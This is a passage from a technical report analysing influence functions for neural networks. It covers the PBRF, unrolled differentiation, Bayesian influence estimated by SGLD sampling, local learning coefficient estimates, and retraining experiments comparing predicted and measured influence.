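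The PBRF also depends on how the parameters represent the function. Its first term involves only outputs, but the penalty measures Euclidean distance between parameters. In the model y = abx, the damped influence and the derivative of the PBRF both range from almost the full value to zero along lines of minima with identical predictions. The PBRF is well defined at each of these points, but two networks that compute the same function can have different PBRFs.

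### Training as a draw from a distribution

The initial parameters and the order of the examples are random, so *Distributional Training Data Attribution* treats a trained network as a draw from a probability distribution over networks. The influence of an example is then the change in this distribution, or in the resulting distribution of a prediction, when the example is left out of the training data. One can measure this change by the shift in the mean, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

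These measures can pick out different examples. In a one-dimensional regression from the paper, removing the example with the largest Wasserstein effect made the predictions of different runs much more spread out but shifted their mean only modestly. A different example had the largest effect on the mean. The paper also ranked 20 random deletions, each of 10% of the training data, by their measured effects. The ranking by mean and the ranking by variance shared on average 8% of their top tenth on a dataset about concrete and 11% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, compared with the 10% expected from unrelated rankings.

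To predict such changes without retraining, one can differentiate through the training run, a method called unrolled differentiation. Let rₜ be the derivative of the parameters after t steps with respect to the weight of example i. With learning rate ηₜ and batches of B examples, differentiating each update of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gives

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ − (ηₜ/B) Σₖ ∇²ℓₖ(wₜ) rₜ − (ηₜ/B) ∇ℓᵢ(wₜ),

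where the sum runs over the current batch and the last term appears only if example i is in that batch. The derivative starts at zero, and one can update it alongside the parameters. This requires one such vector for each example, or group of examples, under study.

The paper's Theorem 2 describes the long-run behaviour of rₜ. Under the assumptions below, when the parameters converge to a local minimum w, the derivative approaches the set of vectors

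−H⁺∇ℓᵢ(w) + v, with Hv = 0.

Here H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H. Multiplying the first term by the query gradient gives the pseudoinverse influence formula, −∇ℓⱼᵀH⁺∇ℓᵢ. If the gradients have no component in the null space of H (the flat directions), the damped formula approaches this value as γ goes to zero. The vector v lies in that null space, and the theorem does not constrain its size.

For very small steps, SGD follows the equations

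dw/dt = −∇L(w), dr/dt = −H(w)r − ∇ℓᵢ(w).

In a direction with constant curvature h, where the example's gradient has a constant component g, the solution is r(t) = −g(1 − e^(−ht))/h. It approaches the classical answer, −g/h, once t is much larger than 1/h. If h = 0, the solution is −gt, which grows without limit unless g = 0.

The proof extends this calculation to a Hessian that changes during training. As the parameters converge, the part of the error in the curved directions shrinks to zero, but nothing shrinks the part in the flat directions, so v depends on the whole path of training. By a standard argument, SGD with decreasing step sizes eventually follows the continuous equations closely enough that the result also holds for SGD.

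The same calculation shows that damping with γ = 1/t, which gives −g/(h + 1/t), has nearly the same effect as stopping at time t. The two expressions agree when h = 0 and when ht is large. At ht = 1, stopping gives −0.63g/h and damping gives −0.50g/h. Bae and colleagues similarly describe the proximity penalty as the effect of taking only a limited number of gradient steps from the trained parameters.

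### Where the assumptions hold

In words, Theorem 2 assumes the following:

- The Hessian and the gradient of example i are bounded and change smoothly enough (both are Lipschitz continuous).
- The learning rates shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, while the sum of their squares is finite.
- The parameters and the derivative rₜ stay bounded during training.
- At every local minimum, the gradient of example i has no component in the flat directions of the Hessian.
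- One positive number lies below every nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian at every local minimum.
- Near the set of minima, gradient descent in continuous time converges uniformly, and the distance to its end point, added up over time, is bounded.

These conditions are much weaker than strict convexity. They allow a smooth curve of minima, such as the hyperbola ab = p in the product model, as long as training stays in a bounded region. The condition on the example's gradient holds for symmetries that the example's loss shares with the training loss, such as rescaling a hidden unit. If G replaces H, the condition holds for every training example under squared error or cross-entropy, because moving along a flat direction of G changes no training example's loss to first order.

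However, the condition on the eigenvalues fails near a crossing of minima. For the model y = abx with best product zero, the nonzero eigenvalue at the point (a, 0) is Sa², which approaches zero as a does. The condition also fails wherever the rank of the Hessian drops along a connected set of minima, because eigenvalues change continuously and one that is zero at a point and positive nearby must take arbitrarily small positive values. The condition therefore requires the Hessian to have constant rank on each connected piece of the set.

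Despite this failure, the pseudoinverse formula gives the correct limit if gradient descent ends at (a, 0) with a ≠ 0, even near the crossing. But the time to reach that limit is proportional to 1/(Sa²), so it is 10,000 times longer at a = 0.01 than at a = 1, and no single training time is enough for all these end points.

The conclusion fails in the squared-mean model with sample mean zero. At the only minimum, w = 0, the eigenvalue condition holds because H is zero and has no nonzero eigenvalues, and the gradient condition holds because every gradient is zero. The convergence condition fails because w shrinks like 1/√(4nt) under continuous-time gradient descent, so the integral of its distance from zero over time is infinite.

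Meanwhile, the derivative r grows like yᵢ√(t/n)/2. The query gradient shrinks at the same rate, and their product converges to

−yᵢyⱼ/(2n).

The pseudoinverse formula gives zero, while differentiating through training gives the average of the retrained minimiser's two one-sided responses, which are −yᵢyⱼ/n and zero. If the sample mean ȳ is small but nonzero, the derivative stays near this average for a training time of order 1/(n|ȳ|), and only then approaches the classical answer for the sign of ȳ.

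Noise causes a similar delay in models whose minima would otherwise form a curve. In the example from singular learning theory, the curvature of the summed loss was about 2n across the valley and of order 1 along it. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue is positive, as the theorem requires, but the derivative takes on the order of n times as long to converge along the valley as across it. With 10,000 examples, a run can settle across the valley long before the classical term along it appears. The damped formula describes such a run better than the pseudoinverse formula does.

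The flat component v can also affect the predicted influence on a query outside the training set. In a network with more parameters than training outputs, some directions change no training output to first order but do change the outputs on new inputs, so the query gradient has a component along them. For generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, the paper notes that v is zero throughout training. In a nonlinear network, the flat directions change as the parameters move, so a movement made along a curved direction can later lie along a flat one.

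### The test on concrete data

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* tests Theorem 2 on the UCI Concrete dataset, where a network predicts the strength of concrete from eight inputs. The test compares the influence formula's estimates of changes in a query prediction with those from unrolled differentiation. Their correlation reaches about 90% late in training and is higher for smaller learning rates, consistent with the theorem. The paper also finds that only a tiny share of the query gradient lies in the flat directions of the Hessian.

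These results come from very small networks. The paper describes two for this dataset, one with three hidden layers of 128 units (about 34,000 parameters) and one with two hidden layers of 64 units (about 4,800), but does not specify which the test used. A correlation of 90% means that a linear fit to one prediction explains about 81% of the variance in the other. The correlation does not show whether the formula gets the size of the changes right, and it compares two predictions rather than a prediction and a retrained network.

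The tiny flat share is also only indirect evidence about v, because the test measures the query gradient and not the derivative of the parameters. The contribution of v to the prediction is its product with the query gradient, so even a small flat component in that gradient could matter if v is large.

In practice, using the pseudoinverse also requires deciding which eigenvalues count as zero. The paper's implementation first adds damping equal to the weight decay (the penalty on the size of the weights), then sets eigenvalues below 10⁻⁴ times the largest to zero. The inverse therefore gives a very large weight to directions just above this cutoff and no weight to those just below it. The cutoff has much the same role as γ, and the theorem assumes exact zeros and does not determine either value.

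The paper's retraining experiments show another limit: shifting each trained network by the influence formula did not predict well how the variance of predictions across training runs would change. This was true of all the influence functions that the paper tried, including one with the exact Hessian. Only unrolled differentiation did well.

### A map between low-temperature distributions

Theorem 3 of the same paper replaces SGD with a Boltzmann distribution, with density proportional to exp(−L(w)/T). The temperature T controls how tightly the distribution concentrates around the lowest losses. The paper uses this distribution as a model of training because noisy gradient methods can converge to such a distribution in the long run.

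Changing the weight of example i by ε changes the loss to L + εℓᵢ and gives a new Boltzmann distribution. The theorem concerns the small shift w → w + εr(w) that, when applied to every draw from the old distribution, best matches the new one as T goes to zero. The mismatch is T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the limit, it equals the average reweighted loss after the shift minus the lowest possible reweighted loss.

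At a minimum, the part of this excess that depends on r is, to second order,

ε²(½rᵀHr + ∇ℓᵢᵀr).

If the example's gradient has no flat component, r = −H⁺∇ℓᵢ minimizes this. The paper concludes that the pseudoinverse formula gives an optimal shift. It assumes that the first three derivatives of the example losses are bounded and that example i has the same loss at every global minimum. It also assumes that the nonzero eigenvalues at the global minima have a positive lower bound, which again rules out crossings.

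At this order, however, adding a flat component to r changes nothing, so which shift is better depends on the next term. The paper's proof assumes a strict difference at second order, so it does not cover this case. The squared-mean model with sample mean zero is a counterexample, once we change the losses far from w = 0 to keep their derivatives bounded. The pseudoinverse formula gives r = 0 for this model, but shifting every draw by a constant εc changes the reweighted loss by about −ε³yᵢc², which lowers the loss when ε is small and has the same sign as yᵢ.

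No smooth shift of this form follows the new minimum in that model, because the minimum moves to w = √(εyᵢ/n), which is much larger than any fixed multiple of ε when ε is small. The theorem compares only shifts proportional to ε, so even the best of them can miss the main response.

The low-temperature limit also differs from the large-sample limit of a Bayesian posterior. The posterior has T = 1 for the summed loss, or T = 1/n for the average loss, so in a regular model adding data has much the same effect as lowering the temperature. But along a valley of minima, the posterior stays spread out no matter how much data there is, while taking T → 0 with fixed data concentrates the distribution on the lowest points. Multiplying the divergence by T also hides differences in shape, because T times any bounded divergence goes to zero.

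### Damping as a restriction on the posterior

The Bayesian argument for damping does not need low temperatures. The local posterior that Kreer and colleagues use has a density proportional to

exp(−L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − ŵ‖²).

If ŵ is a local minimum, it is also a peak of this density, and H + γI takes the place of H in the Laplace approximation. The leading term of the covariance then gives

BIF(i, j) ≈ −∇ℓⱼᵀ(H + γI)⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

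The damping constant therefore equals the precision of the local prior, and the damped formula is a first approximation to a covariance that exists even when H has no inverse.

In their experiments, Kreer and colleagues also multiply the training loss by an inverse temperature β. The leading term then becomes 1/β times the damped influence with damping γ/β, so changing β changes both the scale of the influences and the effective damping.

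The leading term leaves out the curvature of the individual losses, the higher-order terms and the non-Gaussian shape of the posterior. In a nearly flat direction, these omitted parts can account for all of the influence, as they do in the squared-mean model when the sample mean is zero.

In the same model, the penalty alone would let w vary over a range of about 1/√γ, where the quartic loss nw⁴/2 is of order n/γ². Damping therefore justifies the omission only when γ is much larger than √n, which makes the local posterior close to a Gaussian. The penalty then makes the omitted influence negligible by suppressing it. The local BIF is about −2yᵢyⱼ/γ², much smaller than the value of about −0.27yᵢyⱼ/n without localisation.

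If γ is set to 0.01n, the damping Koh and Liang used, it equals √n at 10,000 examples and exceeds √n for larger datasets. In this model, damping that grows in proportion to the dataset therefore makes the leading term more accurate for the local posterior, but it also makes the local posterior less like the full posterior.

Omitted terms can also add up over many directions. The next term of the expansion is −½ tr(Hⱼ(H + γI)⁻¹Hᵢ(H + γI)⁻¹), where Hᵢ and Hⱼ are the Hessians of the two example losses. Suppose a network has a million directions in which the total curvature is zero but one example's loss has curvature 0.01, and let γ = 10. This term then contributes −0.5 to that example's self-influence, even if the gradient of its loss is zero. The Gaussian approximation may be inaccurate in such a case, but the calculation shows that many small curvatures can matter in combination.

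The equivalence between damping and localisation also depends on ŵ being a stationary point. In the Gaussian mean example with 100 observations, suppose training stops at θ = 0.5 and γ = 10. The local posterior uses the original labels, so its centre moves to 0.045, most of the way to the sample mean. For a training point at 2 and a query at 1, the local BIF is about −0.0170. The PBRF replaces the labels with the network's outputs and stays centred at 0.5, and its influence is −0.0068, the same as the damped formula gives at the stopped parameters. The two constructions agree to leading order at the sample mean, but before convergence they describe different changes to the model.

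## Measurements of curvature and posterior shape in trained networks

The damped formula agrees with the covariance under the local posterior when the losses are close to quadratic over the region that this posterior covers and their linear terms dominate. In a model with one or two parameters, researchers can check these conditions by calculation, but in a trained network they have to measure. Three claims about the geometry are easy to confuse: that many eigenvalues of the Hessian H are close to zero, that some are exactly zero, and that the loss is not quadratic in the flat directions. Only the third implies that the local posterior is non-Gaussian. If the loss is exactly quadratic and H + γI is positive definite, the local posterior is exactly Gaussian however many eigenvalues of H are zero.

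### What a Hessian spectrum can establish

Murfet and colleagues credit Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) with observing that the eigenvalues of neural network Hessians concentrate around zero. This supports the first claim and explains why the undamped inverse Hessian is so unstable.

The second claim is harder to check by measurement. A network with two million parameters has a Hessian with four trillion entries, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot distinguish zero from an eigenvalue ten million times smaller than the largest one. The evidence for exact zeros comes from symmetries, such as the rescaling of a ReLU unit. These guarantee a zero eigenvalue only at a stationary point, so a network whose training stopped early can have an exact symmetry and no eigenvalue that is exactly zero. The loss is still constant along the curve of rescaled parameters, but the curve bends, and the Hessian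 measures curvature along a straight line. Along the tangent to the curve, that curvature is minus twice the dot product of the unit's incoming weights and bias with their gradient, which can have either sign.

A Hessian spectrum cannot test the third claim, because the Hessian contains only second derivatives. Testing it requires measuring the loss at different distances along a flat direction. Doubling the distance multiplies a quadratic rise by 4 and a quartic rise by 16. Even a quartic rise does not necessarily make influence functions fail. In the model y = abx, if the best value of ab is 1, the minima form a hyperbola through a = b = 1. Moving from that point along the tangent to (1 + t, 1 − t) changes the product to 1 − t² and raises the loss by St⁴/2. The local posterior curves along the hyperbola and is not Gaussian, but the pseudoinverse formula still gives the correct influence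 at every point on the hyperbola.

### Laplace approximations of small networks

When Murfet and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to the last two layers of small networks, with the earlier layers frozen, it predicted new data very badly, as one would expect from singular learning theory. But a control in the same experiment makes this result hard to interpret.

As a control, the authors applied the Laplace approximation to only the last layer, where they expected it to be sound. For each method, they fitted the average error on new data as a constant divided by n. Across four architectures, the constant ranged from 1.3 to 6.4 for Monte Carlo sampling of the last layer, from 1.4 to 10.7 for a single trained network, and from 1,121 to 2,155 for the last-layer Laplace approximation.

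A non-Gaussian posterior cannot explain this failure. The output is linear in the nine last-layer weights and the noise is Gaussian with known variance, so the log-likelihood is exactly quadratic in those weights. With a Gaussian prior, their posterior is exactly Gaussian, and a correct Laplace approximation would reproduce it. The first claim is a more likely explanation. If the data barely constrain some combination of weights and the approximation leaves out the prior, the Gaussian becomes extremely wide in that direction. The same fault may explain much of the failure on two layers. The experiment is therefore good evidence against inverting a near-singular Hessian without damping, but it tells us little about the shape of the posterior.

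### Sampling near a trained network

For larger networks, researchers draw samples from the local posterior. With L̄ for the mean training loss, L/n, and β for the inverse temperature, the version that Kreer and colleagues sample from has density proportional to

exp(−nβ L̄(w) − (γ/2)‖w − ŵ‖²).

The n examples then count as nβ examples. Kreer and colleagues tune nβ as a single number, arguing that the effective dataset size for a network trained by gradient steps is not obviously n.

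The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step draws a minibatch of m examples and applies the update

w ← w − (ε/2)[(nβ/m) Σₖ ∇ℓₖ(w) + γ(w − ŵ)] + √ε η,

where the sum runs over the minibatch, ε is the step size and η is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The first term in the brackets pulls towards low loss, the second pulls back towards the trained parameters, and the noise keeps the chain moving. For small steps and long runs on a well-behaved loss, the visited parameters are approximately draws from the local posterior.

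The BIF estimator then works as follows:

1. Start a chain at ŵ.
2. At every step, compute and store the loss on each training example and each query of interest.
3. Draw a minibatch and apply the SGLD update.
4. Repeat for T steps in each of several independent chains, and discard an initial stretch (the burn-in) if desired.
5. Pool the stored losses, and take minus the sample covariance between each training example's loss and each query's loss.

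No step requires a Hessian, and most of the computation goes into evaluating all the examples at every draw. Examples with highly variable losses dominate the covariances, so Kreer and colleagues also divide by the standard deviations and report correlations. In their language-model experiments, they usually vary only the attention weights and hold the others fixed, so those influences describe a slice of the local posterior.

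### The local learning coefficient

The same samples yield a one-number summary of the geometry. *The Local Learning Coefficient* estimates the learning coefficient λ near a single minimum. In large samples, and apart from noise, the scaled excess loss has mean λ, so the estimator is its average over the local posterior:

λ̂ = nβ(E[L̄(w)] − L̄(ŵ)).

The paper sets the inverse temperature β to 1/log n, which is about 0.09 for 50,000 examples. This higher temperature weakens the noise term, which is multiplied by √β in the exponent.

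How much does a low estimate reveal? For a quadratic loss the average has an exact value. If the summed loss has curvature hₖ in direction k, then

λ̂ = ½ Σₖ βhₖ/(βhₖ + γ).

A direction with curvature far above γ/β adds about 1/2 to the estimate, as in a regular model, and a flatter direction adds less. Suppose a model has 1,000 directions, each with βhₖ equal to γ/100. The estimate is about 5 instead of d/2 = 500, even though every direction has positive curvature and the local posterior is exactly Gaussian. An estimate far below d/2 therefore supports the first of the three claims but doesn't settle the other two.

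Estimates of λ can be checked in deep linear networks because Aoyagi derived a formula for their learning coefficients. These networks multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn without any nonlinearity, so they compute only linear functions, but their minima cross in complicated ways. *The Local Learning Coefficient* reports close agreement with the formula's values in networks of up to 100 million parameters, both at exact minima of the expected loss and at minima that gradient descent found. For ResNet18, an image classifier, the true values are unknown, so the paper compares networks trained with different settings. Those trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower estimates and higher test accuracy.

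### An estimate that looks like a quartic loss

Murfet and colleagues, who had earlier estimated λ without a localising prior, drew the stronger conclusion that the expected loss does not behave like a quadratic form near its minima. Their model was a ReLU network with two inputs, five hidden units and 21 parameters, fitted to 1,000 examples. The true function was a sum of three, four or five ReLU units in a symmetric arrangement, and the estimates of λ were 0.53, 0.54 and 0.56 respectively. With five true units, the correct parameters form a smooth five-dimensional set, so λ would be (21 − 5)/2 = 8 if the loss grew quadratically away from this set. They based their conclusion on the gap between this value and the estimate.

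A direct calculation, original to this report, gives 8 after all. At a correct parameter, the derivatives of the output with respect to one unit's two incoming weights and its bias are proportional to x₁, x₂ and 1 on the side of a line where the unit is active, and zero on the other side. The five units' lines are all different and cross the input region, so the resulting 15 functions and the constant function from the output bias are linearly independent. The Hessian of the expected loss therefore has rank 16 at every correct parameter, and the loss grows quadratically in all 16 directions perpendicular to the set of correct parameters.

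The estimate probably went wrong because most of the samples came from networks whose hidden units are inactive and whose output is constant. At β = 1/log n, the temperature for which Watanabe's method is designed, 1,000 examples count as 145. Replacing the true function with its mean then lowers the tempered log-likelihood by only about 10. Reproducing the function requires precise values in 16 directions, and under a prior that gives every weight a standard deviation of 50, this reduces the log of the posterior mass by far more. A constant network has a single parameter to fit, so its λ is ½, close to all three estimates. Smooth SiLU networks gave almost the same numbers, which we would also expect under this explanation.

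The example shows why localisation also matters for influence. Without it, a sampler can leave the region around the trained network and return accurate covariances for a different region.

### How accurate the samplers are

The standard convergence guarantees for SGLD do not cover deep linear networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that most of these guarantees assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the origin. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient exceeds any such limit when N > 1. They also cite a theorem that the full-gradient version of SGLD diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly.

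A one-parameter example suggests why local sampling can still work. For the loss w⁴, a step without noise takes w to w(1 − 2εnβw² − εγ/2). Kreer and colleagues used ε = 10⁻⁵, nβ = 200 and γ = 10,000 on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. With these settings, the step overshoots zero and lands farther from it only if |w| exceeds about 22. The localising prior has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a chain of ordinary length will practically never reach the unstable region, although an endless one eventually would. Hitchcock and Hoogland treat the success of local sampling as an open theoretical problem, and single out the question of what determines the region a chain effectively explores.

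Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore measured directly how accurately five samplers recover λ in deep linear networks. The earlier comparison in *The Local Learning Coefficient* used randomly generated parameters and the smallest λ on the set of minima, which is only a lower bound for the value at a given point. Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed parameters whose own λ they could compute. Some were the most degenerate points, where many pieces of the set of minima meet, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Others were more typical minima in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because the exact calculation takes too much computation for larger ones.

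Plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima but consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate points. Some step sizes brought its average error there close to zero, but a significant fraction of runs diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that rescale the steps for each parameter, as the RMSProp and Adam optimisers do, gave accurate estimates at degenerate points over a wider range of step sizes and with less variance, but they overestimated λ at typical minima.

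The bias of plain SGLD is a problem for influence functions because it appears where the Gaussian approximation is worst. When SGLD underestimates λ, the sampled losses are too low on average, so their covariances may also be too small. The benchmark does not measure covariances, however, and a sampler could get the average loss right but the covariance between two losses wrong.

Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of singularity. Their λ always equals half the local codimension, which is the dimension of the parameter space minus that of the set of minima. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that in general this is only an upper bound. For example, the model that sets a Gaussian mean to w² has codimension 1, but its λ is ¼ rather than ½.

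Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried the samplers on single attention heads in a four-layer language model, where no true values exist. The RMSProp variant gave consistent estimates throughout training, and plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp variant returned invalid numbers, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong ones.

### The balance between data and localisation

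Even a perfect sampler measures only the distribution defined by its settings. In a direction where the mean loss has curvature h, the local posterior has precision nβh + γ, so the data and the localising prior have equal weight when h = γ/(nβ). This ratio acts as a damping constant for the Hessian of the mean loss and can be compared with the 0.01 that Koh and Liang used.

The table lists settings that Kreer and colleagues report. The ratio and the last column are this report's own calculations and assume plain SGLD. The last column gives the number of steps, 1/(εγ), that a chain starting at ŵ needs to reach 63% of its final variance in a flat direction.

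| Network and data | nβ | γ | γ/(nβ) | Draws per chain | Steps to 63% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1, ImageNet | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 10,000 | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| Pythia-2.8B, main language runs | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 | 1,000 | 179 |
| Pythia models, timing runs | 30 | 300 | 10 | 500 | 667 |
| Pythia-14M, fine-tuning | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 | 300 | 10 |

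The ratio of 50 in the CIFAR-10 runs is 5,000 times Koh and Liang's damping. In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, Kreer and colleagues set EK-FAC's damping factor to 10⁻⁸. The two methods therefore used very different amounts of localisation, so a difference between their results cannot be attributed to the Gaussian approximation alone.

Curvature well below the ratio barely affects the samples. With a ratio of 50, a direction of curvature 5 has 91% of the variance it would have without any data. If nearly all directions lie well below the ratio and the individual losses are close to linear over the sampled region, the BIF becomes

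BIF(i, j) ≈ −∇ℓⱼ·∇ℓᵢ/γ.

Apart from sign and scale, this is gradient similarity, a simple baseline that multiplies two gradients and ignores curvature. Strong localisation can thus make a method meant to capture more geometry than the Hessian capture less. This conclusion is inferred from the settings, and how far it applies depends on each network's spectrum.

The assumption of near-linear losses is also uncertain. The samples have a standard deviation of only 0.01 in a flat direction of the CIFAR-10 network, but the network has almost two million parameters, so their typical distance from ŵ is about 14 if most directions are flat. Over that distance, the curvature of individual losses can contribute to the covariance. The BIF predicted retraining better than gradient similarity on CIFAR-10, so the limit cannot describe those runs completely.

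The settings may have affected the ImageNet runs, which have the highest ratio in the table. For an image of a lemon, training images of oranges were helpful according to the BIF and harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both results may be right at different resolutions, because images of oranges help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder for the network to tell a lemon from an orange. They add that their settings may have been too coarse to show the finer distinction.

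Short chains are a separate source of error. In the timing runs, a plain SGLD chain would reach only about half of its target variance in a flat direction by its last step, though accuracy mattered less there because those runs compared computing time. The main Pythia chains were long enough to reach the target, but successive draws resemble each other. If the losses vary mainly along flat directions, the 5,000 draws from five chains determine a covariance about as well as 14 independent draws would, and the 400 draws on CIFAR-10 about as well as 20. The standard error of a correlation near zero would then be 0.2 to 0.3, small enough to find the strongest influences but not to rank weak ones. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes another way to measure the volume around a trained network, similarly objects that SGLD-based estimates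 of λ need many epochs to equilibrate and an ad hoc localising term.

The RMSProp variant rescales the sampler's steps, which is called preconditioning, and this changes these figures. Kreer and colleagues found that such variants gave better results over a wider range of settings. A fixed rescaling of the whole update, including the variance of the noise, changes how quickly each direction approaches the target distribution but does not change the target. In a short run this still alters the effective ratio, because a direction that has not yet spread out behaves as if γ were larger. If the sampler rescales the loss gradient and the noise variance by a factor g but not the pull towards ŵ, the target changes, and the ratio in that direction becomes γ/(g·nβ). With g = 100, the CIFAR-10 ratio would fall from 50 to 0.5, and the loss could shape the samples in many more directions.

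## Retraining experiments

The most direct test of an influence estimate is to change the training data, train again and check whether the query loss moves as predicted. Koh and Liang found good agreement for models with a few thousand parameters. Experiments on larger networks have mostly found weak agreement, and researchers disagree about the cause. Possible causes include singular geometry, training that stopped early, random differences between runs, approximate matrix inversion and the choice of initial parameters for retraining.

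### Leave-one-out retraining and the linear datamodelling score

In leave-one-out retraining, researchers delete one example, train the network again and record how the loss on a query changes. The influence function predicts a change of −IF(i, j). Researchers repeat the retraining for a few dozen examples and correlate the predicted changes with the measured ones. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of changes follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation compares only their ranks. Neither detects predictions that are all too large by the same factor.

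Retraining can begin from the original random initialisation (a cold start) or from the trained network (a warm start). A warm start needs less computation and is closer to the formula, which describes a small movement away from ŵ.

The linear datamodelling score (LDS) uses larger changes to the data. Researchers train a network on each of many random subsets of the training set and measure the query losses. For a subset D, the predicted loss on query j is, up to a constant,

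Σ_{i in D} IF(i, j).

The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and measured losses. Removing thousands of examples has a much larger effect than removing one, so random differences between runs matter less. But the straight-line extrapolation also has to cover a much larger change. The LDS can therefore be low even when the derivative is exact, as in the squared-mean model, where removing half the data often moves the sample mean across zero.

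### Depth, width and weight decay

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran leave-one-out tests on networks of increasing size. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, because a network for it is small enough that its Hessian can be inverted exactly. Their network had one hidden layer of five ReLU units. They trained it on the full dataset for 60,000 steps, then deleted one example at a time, each time training for another 7,500 steps from the full-dataset parameters. They measured influence on the test example with the highest loss and limited the comparison to the most influential sixth of the training examples.

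The Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. The Hessian of the network without weight decay was singular, so damping of 0.001 was added before it was inverted.

Singularity is only one possible cause of the drop to 0.51, because weight decay changes several things at once. Its penalty adds curvature to both the formula and the retraining objective, so both limit movement in flat directions, whereas damping adds curvature only to the formula. Without weight decay, a classifier that gets all its training examples right can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident, so there may be no minimum to reach. The curvature then shrinks because the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1, whether or not any parameters are redundant.

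Larger networks also did worse. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and a network eight layers deep had a considerably lower correlation than shallow ones. Basu and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which grew with depth. That explanation concerns the directions in which the loss curves most, whereas singularity concerns the flattest directions. Both explanations could be true, but evidence for one does not support the other.

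The next tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each network, the 40 training examples with the largest predicted influence on a query were selected, and retraining started from the trained parameters and ran for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives Spearman correlations for the test example with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
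|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, the estimates get worse as the networks get larger. The small convolutional network has 2,600 parameters, LeNet has 44,000, and the ResNets have many more. Removing weight decay lowers every correlation on MNIST but raises three of the five on CIFAR-10. With 40 examples, a correlation whose true value is zero has a standard error of about 0.16, so these three increases could be chance. The drops for the small network on MNIST and LeNet on CIFAR-10 are too large to be chance.

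The choice of examples also matters. For the small convolutional network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across queries. It was much lower for training examples from the 30th percentile of influence than for the most influential ones. An estimate can therefore reliably find the strongest influences but fail to rank the rest.

On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million parameters and 1.2 million training images. For each of two random test images, they deleted the 50 most influential training images one at a time, retraining for two epochs (passes through the training data) after each deletion. All the correlations between estimated and actual influence were below 0.15. But two more epochs on the complete dataset lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679 and raised it on the other by 0.066. A single image among 1.2 million is unlikely to have an effect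 that large. They suggest deleting groups of images at this scale instead.

### Repeating the Iris experiment

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different initialisations. Using an analysis of variance, they found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They attribute the difference from the earlier result to that study's lack of statistical tests. The largest eigenvalue grew with width and depth, as before, so steeper curvature did not make the estimates noticeably worse in these networks.

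Unlike the original experiment, the repetition by Epifano and colleagues computed influences for the last layer only and retrained only that layer after each deletion. With the earlier layers fixed, fitting the last layer of a classifier is a convex problem, unaffected by the crossings that arise between layers where one weight multiplies another. A null result in this setting shows that influence functions can work on the output layer of networks of several sizes, but it does not test the full network's geometry. A non-significant result also does not establish that an effect is zero.

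Part of the earlier pattern held. Regularised networks gave better estimates on Iris, and Bayesian networks, which learn a mean and a variance for each weight, gave the best. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten repeats, only a small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation. The Bayesian networks had no advantage on either dataset.

The paper mainly criticizes how researchers validate influence functions. It shows two experiments with Spearman correlations of about 0.85, although the predicted and true changes have similar patterns in one and differ greatly in the other. During retraining, the query loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST. The paper interprets the jump as a sign that the network had left its original minimum. If so, the retrained network is a poor reference for a formula that describes movement near that minimum.

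### Splitting the gap into five parts

Influence estimates and retrained networks differ for several reasons, and Bae and colleagues measured each separately. They compared six versions of a network with one example deleted, where each version changes one thing about the version before it:

1. Retrain from the original initialisation.
2. Retrain from the trained parameters instead.
3. Add a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, which corresponds to damping.
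4. Replace the training loss with a term that holds the outputs near their current values, which gives the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).
5. Linearise the network's outputs and take a quadratic approximation of the loss.
6. Compute the influence estimate with an approximate solver.

Each gap is the distance between the outputs of two neighbouring versions, averaged over the training data. The five gaps are warm-start, proximity, non-convergence, linearisation and solver. The study used 20 random deletions per network and, in most cases, damping of 0.001 for the average loss. The units depend on the task, so the numbers in the table are comparable only within a row.

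| Network and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two hidden layers, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Two hidden layers, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
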